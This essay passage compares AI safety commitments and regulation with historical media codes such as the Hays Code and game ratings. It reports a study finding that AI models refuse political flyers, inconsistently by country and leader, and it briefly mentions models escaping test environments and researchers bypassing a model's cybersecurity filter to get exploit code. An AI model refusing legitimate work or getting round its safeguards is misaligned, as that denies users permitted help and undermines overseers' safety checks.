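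Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports, so the gap is not clear evidence that the association made them comply.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is simpler to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies that March. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The xAI document was a draft, and the company missed its own three-month target for finishing it. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on METR's list, and they do not seem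 to have faced any consequences for missing the deadline.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the first framework of this kind. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with one without that promise. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead".

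The argument is that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals. It also says it will delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

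Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft, told *TIME* that the change was understandable but showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Another objection is that the old commitment to pause mattered most if competitors were racing ahead, and that such competition was foreseeable in 2023.

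By the tests above, this was mostly erosion, because Anthropic's main reason was what competitors were doing, and it removed the part that could have required the greatest sacrifice. Unlike MGM with *Blow-Up*, it did give its reasons publicly. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models, but signatories may change their approach if they explain it publicly, so it can argue that it has complied with the promise's wording.

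Anthropic could have kept the promise and accepted the losses, so Thomas goes too far in concluding that competition left it no choice. But he is right that it would have borne those losses alone, whereas a studio that cut a scene for Breen in 1935 knew that its main competitors needed the same seal.

### Who could refuse an AI model?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the most obvious candidates to enforce a code. Many developers rent computing power from them or sell through their cloud services, so a joint refusal to host uncertified models would hurt those developers. Like the studios that owned theatres, the three companies also make what they distribute, and they own stakes in other developers. But they earn money from the models they host and face no equivalent of the Catholic boycott. A developer with its own data centres could do without them, and once a company publishes a model's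 weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

Governments can refuse to buy an AI company's products. The AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* contrasts AI with medicines, which the US drug regulator can keep off the market, and calls the controls on entry to the AI market "haphazard". For example, cloud services that hold federal data need a security certificate, but the rest of the sector does not. A company that fails such a test loses the government's business but keeps its other customers. The state can also go beyond self-regulation and use its legal powers, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

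Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Fathom objects in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price the risk until the law settles who is liable for what. Thomas adds that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Cyber insurers have lately reduced their clients' risks, mostly by insisting on familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. This suggests that insurers could penalise obvious carelessness in AI companies, but not that they could recognise a dangerous new model.

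### A private regulator with sanctions

*Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) argues that the AI industry could enforce its own rules. Congress is slow and divided, and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, so Gavoor expects self-regulatory organisations to do much of the governing of American AI in the near term. The strongest of them would write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish violations by withdrawing membership, certification or access to the market. Government could help by tying its purchases to their benchmarks, and Congress could later turn the rules into law. City Journal quotes with approval Gavoor's statement that companies regulate themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention".

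He identifies antitrust law as the main limit. When competitors agree not to make a product, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without weighing its benefits. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that if a professional body for engineers forbade its members to build unsafe AI, a court might weigh the rule's benefits against its harm to competition. The paper claims only that this argument is plausible, not that it would win.

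The American broadcasters' code shows how serious an obstacle antitrust law can be. Its rules included limits on advertising time and a ban on promoting more than one product in a commercial shorter than a minute. The Justice Department sued in 1979, and in 1982 a federal judge held the one-product rule illegal. The broadcasters' association settled and then abandoned the whole code, including programme standards that the government had not challenged. An AI association that ordered a member to shelve a finished model would restrict output much more directly than the broadcasters' code did.

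Congress could remove the antitrust problem by authorising the body. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that stockbrokers must join to trade. FINRA writes rules, fines its members and can expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under Thomas's proposal, the largest AI developers would have to join the new body. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release, and the body could suspend the model if the developer released it without them. Thomas notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all come to support the idea by July 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator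 Stalls* reports that a draft order to create such a body then stalled.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied to the FINRA idea in August 2026, without naming Gavoor. It argued that because the Constitution limits Congress's power to hand coercive authority to private bodies, an organisation that could block a model would need close government supervision. That supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. This happened in securities regulation, where Congress greatly expanded federal control over the private bodies in 1975. Cato prefers several specialised private evaluators, each under an existing agency, with sanctions left to the government.

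This objection is stronger against Thomas's plan than against the kind of voluntary body Gavoor describes, but the voluntary body has the antitrust problem. A drawback of Cato's alternative is that the developer of a general-purpose model might have to satisfy one evaluator on hacking and another on biology, each backed by a different agency. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight.

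### Promises with law behind them

AI companies take some legal risk when they break their promises. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2006, it charged that Take-Two and its subsidiary Rockstar had deceived buyers about the content of the M-rated game *Grand Theft Auto*. The companies settled without paying a fine, but accepted an order under which later violations could cost up to $11,000 each. An AI company that advertised outside testing that never took place could face similar charges.

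Many of the White House promises are too vague to enforce under deception law. It would be hard to prove that a company had not "worked toward" sharing information, or that customers chose its chatbot because they thought it had. A company can also publicly withdraw a promise before breaking it. Deception law punishes false statements, and an announced change of mind is not usually one.

California's 2025 law on safety frameworks, SB 53, goes further by making voluntary promises legally binding. Since January 2026, large developers have had to follow the frameworks they publish, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. These duties also apply to developers that would not have signed the Seoul commitments. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

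The company still writes most of the framework's substance, and it may weaken the text if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A federal law that displaced state rules could also remove the duty. When Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, SB 53 had been in force for almost two months and did not forbid the change.

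## Where the comparison fails: content rules and dangerous capabilities

The media codes seem most comparable to AI companies' content policies. Isackson (2026) makes that comparison in the title of *Is Anthropic Drafting AI’s “Hays Code?” — Part 1*, where he objects to the "behaviorist psychology" he thinks AI ethicists rely on. He wants people to redesign the relationship between humans and AI. In *Is Anthropic Drafting AI’s “Hays Code?” — Part 2*, he questions Anthropic's model Claude about the word "reward", which researchers use for a signal that strengthens some behaviours in training. He argues that such dialogue is a better way to reach understanding than assertion.

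His complaint is about how a company shapes a model's character, while Hays and Breen cut particular scenes from other people's films. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a 20,000-word "constitution", and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the company's decision to base it on practical judgment rather than rigid rules. Its first priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down, which has no counterpart in film regulation. The constitution also belongs to only one company, so a writer whom Claude refuses can try a competitor's model, whereas a film without the Code's seal lost access to the best theatres in the country. In both cases, though, a private body decides what a very large audience may get without giving that audience a vote.

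### Refusals that nobody wrote down

Critics of the film and comics codes mostly complained that the codes forbade too much, and AI models can be overcautious too. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which normally reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its researchers asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders, and used ratings from the nonprofit Freedom House to separate countries that permit such criticism from those that restrict it. They sent the requests from Australia, where the criticism is legal, to models running mainly on American servers.

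On average the models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro would not write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Some models refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The test used few prompts, and the researchers could not tell whether the gap came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. When they asked for opinions instead of flyers, refusal rates did not differ significantly.

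The Production Code similarly required films to represent other nations' institutions and prominent people fairly, and studios that sold films abroad had a commercial reason to obey. But a producer could read the rule and argue about it, because Breen's office had to put in writing where a film broke the Code. By contrast, a model's explanation of its own refusal may be wrong. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users whether a refusal comes from a law, a company policy or government pressure. This is reasonable, but if the model learned to refuse from its training data, the company may not know the reason.

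### PG-13 for a chatbot

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that the PG-13 film rating would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. The standard also covered Meta's AIs, which under the original wording should not give teenagers responses "that would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Instagram Says It's Limiting Teens to PG-13 Content*).

The rating belongs to the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body that Hays once led, and Meta had not contacted the association. Two weeks later the MPA's lawyer demanded that Meta dissociate its "Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the ratings. According to Ortutay (2025), in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*, the MPA objected that parents watch an entire film before rating it, while Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated sorting. The MPA was also defending a trademark, so it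 would probably have objected even if Meta had used a better method.

In December Meta changed its wording to "inspired by" film ratings for ages 13 and over. Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) settled on 31 March 2026. According to the MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to mention PG-13 much less and to add a disclaimer that the MPA neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram. Meta did not have to change the content settings.

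The MPA's objection has merit beyond the trademark issue. Raters watch a film before they rate it, but a label on a chatbot covers replies that do not exist yet, so it can only predict how often they will be suitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reply in 10,000 is unsuitable and a teenager gets 40 replies a day. That teenager will see about three unsuitable replies in two years, but a million such teenagers will see about 1.5 million a year. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) reports that when parents reviewed posts Instagram had recommended to teenagers, most parents objected to fewer than 2% of the posts. It gives no such figure for AI replies.

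Film ratings also miss some of the dangers of chatbots. A chatbot could encourage a lonely 14-year-old to confide in nobody else, using only language that would be allowed in a G-rated film. Meta evidently saw that PG-13 was not enough. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) lists further rules, such as limiting teenagers to AI characters that talk about subjects like sport and education, not romance. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether while it built a new version.

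Game ratings offer a better model. The ESRB's raters rely on publishers to disclose a game's strongest material rather than playing every path through it, and the board warns buyers that its ratings do not cover what players say to each other online. A chatbot's label could similarly report the worst output testers got from a particular version and how often they got it. The evaluators in Frazier's proposal would have to work roughly this way, and parents would have to learn to read the label as a test result that can go out of date.

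### The recall of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, the same model with filters that pass questions on cybersecurity and biology to an older model (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). These filters are both a content policy and the main safety measure, so the usual distinction between content policies and safety commitments does not apply here.

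Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite the filter and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find.

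To bring the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a recall. The department lifted the order on 30 June. By then, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

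Such rules may no longer be voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the recall made the framework voluntary in name only. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch.

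These cases differ in how much choice the company had. Anthropic chose its original filters freely, but it strengthened them while an order was keeping its product off the market, so the new filter was in effect a condition of sale. That experience was closer to that of a film distributor facing a state censorship board, which watched the film, demanded cuts and then let it through. OpenAI received a request, not an order, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Its position was much like that of the Hollywood studios, which cleaned up their films under threat.

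The state boards at least had clear laws behind them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal basis for the recall plausible but notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The rule for foreigners inside the United States applies when a company "releases" technology to them, and a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, partly on this ground. Lifting the order settled neither the legal question nor the terms of the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in October the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

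### Bystanders and false alarms

The media codes mainly protected audiences, especially children, from material that might upset or corrupt them. A label can help parents keep a child away from a film, but it can't protect hospital patients when someone uses an AI model to attack the hospital's computers, because the patients aren't the model's users. The contrast is imperfect, since the senators of 1954 also feared that comics would turn readers into criminals who would harm other people. But a comic could do that only by changing its readers' characters, and the evidence that it did so was poor. A person who already wants to attack a hospital needs only working code. We can therefore learn very little about whether a given model can supply that code from the fact that earlier generations worried too much about comics.

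Critics of the safety commitments, unlike critics of the media codes, fear that the rules forbid too little. The history of overcautious censors is still relevant to safety, because the same filter can draw both complaints. Users objected that Fable's filter was too broad, and the government objected that it let through what it was meant to block.

Both complaints can be right, because a filter that misses fewer attacks usually stops more innocent requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Suppose that ten requests in a million are dangerous. One setting of the filter stops nine of them and also blocks 10,000 harmless requests. A stricter setting stops all ten but blocks 30,000 harmless ones. Blocking another 20,000 harmless requests may be justified if the tenth dangerous request would have shut down a power grid, but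 not to keep one swear word out of a film. A blocked request to Fable also still gets an answer from the older model, which reduces the harm of a false alarm.

This calculation doesn't excuse the refusals that the Oversight Board found. Refusing to write a flyer about a king doesn't prevent an attack. The history of the codes is a warning that a company may defend such refusals as "safety" when they protect only its own comfort.

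### What an inspector can see

Any adult who watched a film could tell whether it contained nudity, but the danger disputed in June was much harder to judge. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought the bypass could help make a cyberweapon work, while Anthropic thought it reproduced what security staff do every day. Deciding who was right required running the same test on weaker models and knowing enough about hacking to judge the results. Anthropic did this itself and reported that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Amazon, whose researchers supplied the original evidence, reportedly invests in Anthropic and provides its computing power. War on the Rocks argues that without a proper institution, public questions end up being decided on the basis of companies' untested claims, which it calls capture.

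Other industries have dealt with this problem. Nuclear inspectors also judge things that the public cannot see, and governments can hire experts and demand access. Only days before the recall, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government power to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous. But testing a model is less complete than rating a film, because a rater can watch the whole film and no tester can try every prompt. By Anthropic's account, American and British government testers, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Within three days of its release, the government had a report of a bypass.

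AI models will also change after testers approve them. Breen could certify a film once because every print was the same. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the recall, argues that AI models will always need patches, as all software does. A rating body may be able to handle such changes. The ESRB, for example, reopened its rating of *Grand Theft Auto* after players found the hidden scene, and an AI body could likewise require a new test after each major update.

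Media parallels are harder to find for a system that acts. An indecent film does no harm until it is shown, so a check before release comes early enough. Escapes from test environments, like those that prompted the 2026 White House accord, can happen before any customer has used the model, so a seal awarded at release would come too late to prevent them. The accord deals with this danger better than a film-style code would, at least as written, because its controls also apply during training.

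### What a law may forbid

American free-speech law eventually protected the media industries from much of the legislation they had feared. *Burstyn* extended that protection to films, and the clearest later case was *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2. The majority held that games are protected speech, so the state had to show that the ban served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

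California could not do so. Its studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small changes in behaviour, and one of its own experts had found similar effects from cartoons. The majority also observed that the ESRB's ratings already did much to keep violent games away from children and to inform parents. So the industry's code, besides preempting laws, helped to defeat one that a legislature had passed.

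AI companies could use the same argument against a law on what chatbots may write. It would work less well against a law that requires them to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, or to protect their model weights from theft, because such a law regulates conduct rather than the ideas in a text. The threat of legislation should therefore be more credible for safety than for content, which would give AI companies more reason to make promises about safety.

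The boundary is not secure, though. Companies can challenge a duty to publish safety reports as compelled speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. These could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required state film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The June order fell far short of this standard. It took effect at once, through a confidential letter that, according to Anthropic, did not give the details of the security concern.

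### Rivals abroad and models to download

Hollywood's code worked while a few studios controlled the most important theatres. A few American companies likewise build the most capable AI models, but they can't stop others from supplying slightly weaker ones. When Anthropic repeated the test from Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, found the same flaws as Fable. Recalling Fable did not affect access to Kimi. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls on downloadable models can work only at the right chokepoints. American law may offer few other options, since *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

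A promise by a few leading companies can still be useful, because new capabilities tend to appear in their models first. While only selected partners have Mythos 5, they can find and repair security flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. When a film studio declined to make a film in 1935, its restraint did not give anyone useful time to prepare. For AI, most of the benefit could come from a delay of some months, provided that defenders use the time and that a downloadable model does not catch up first.
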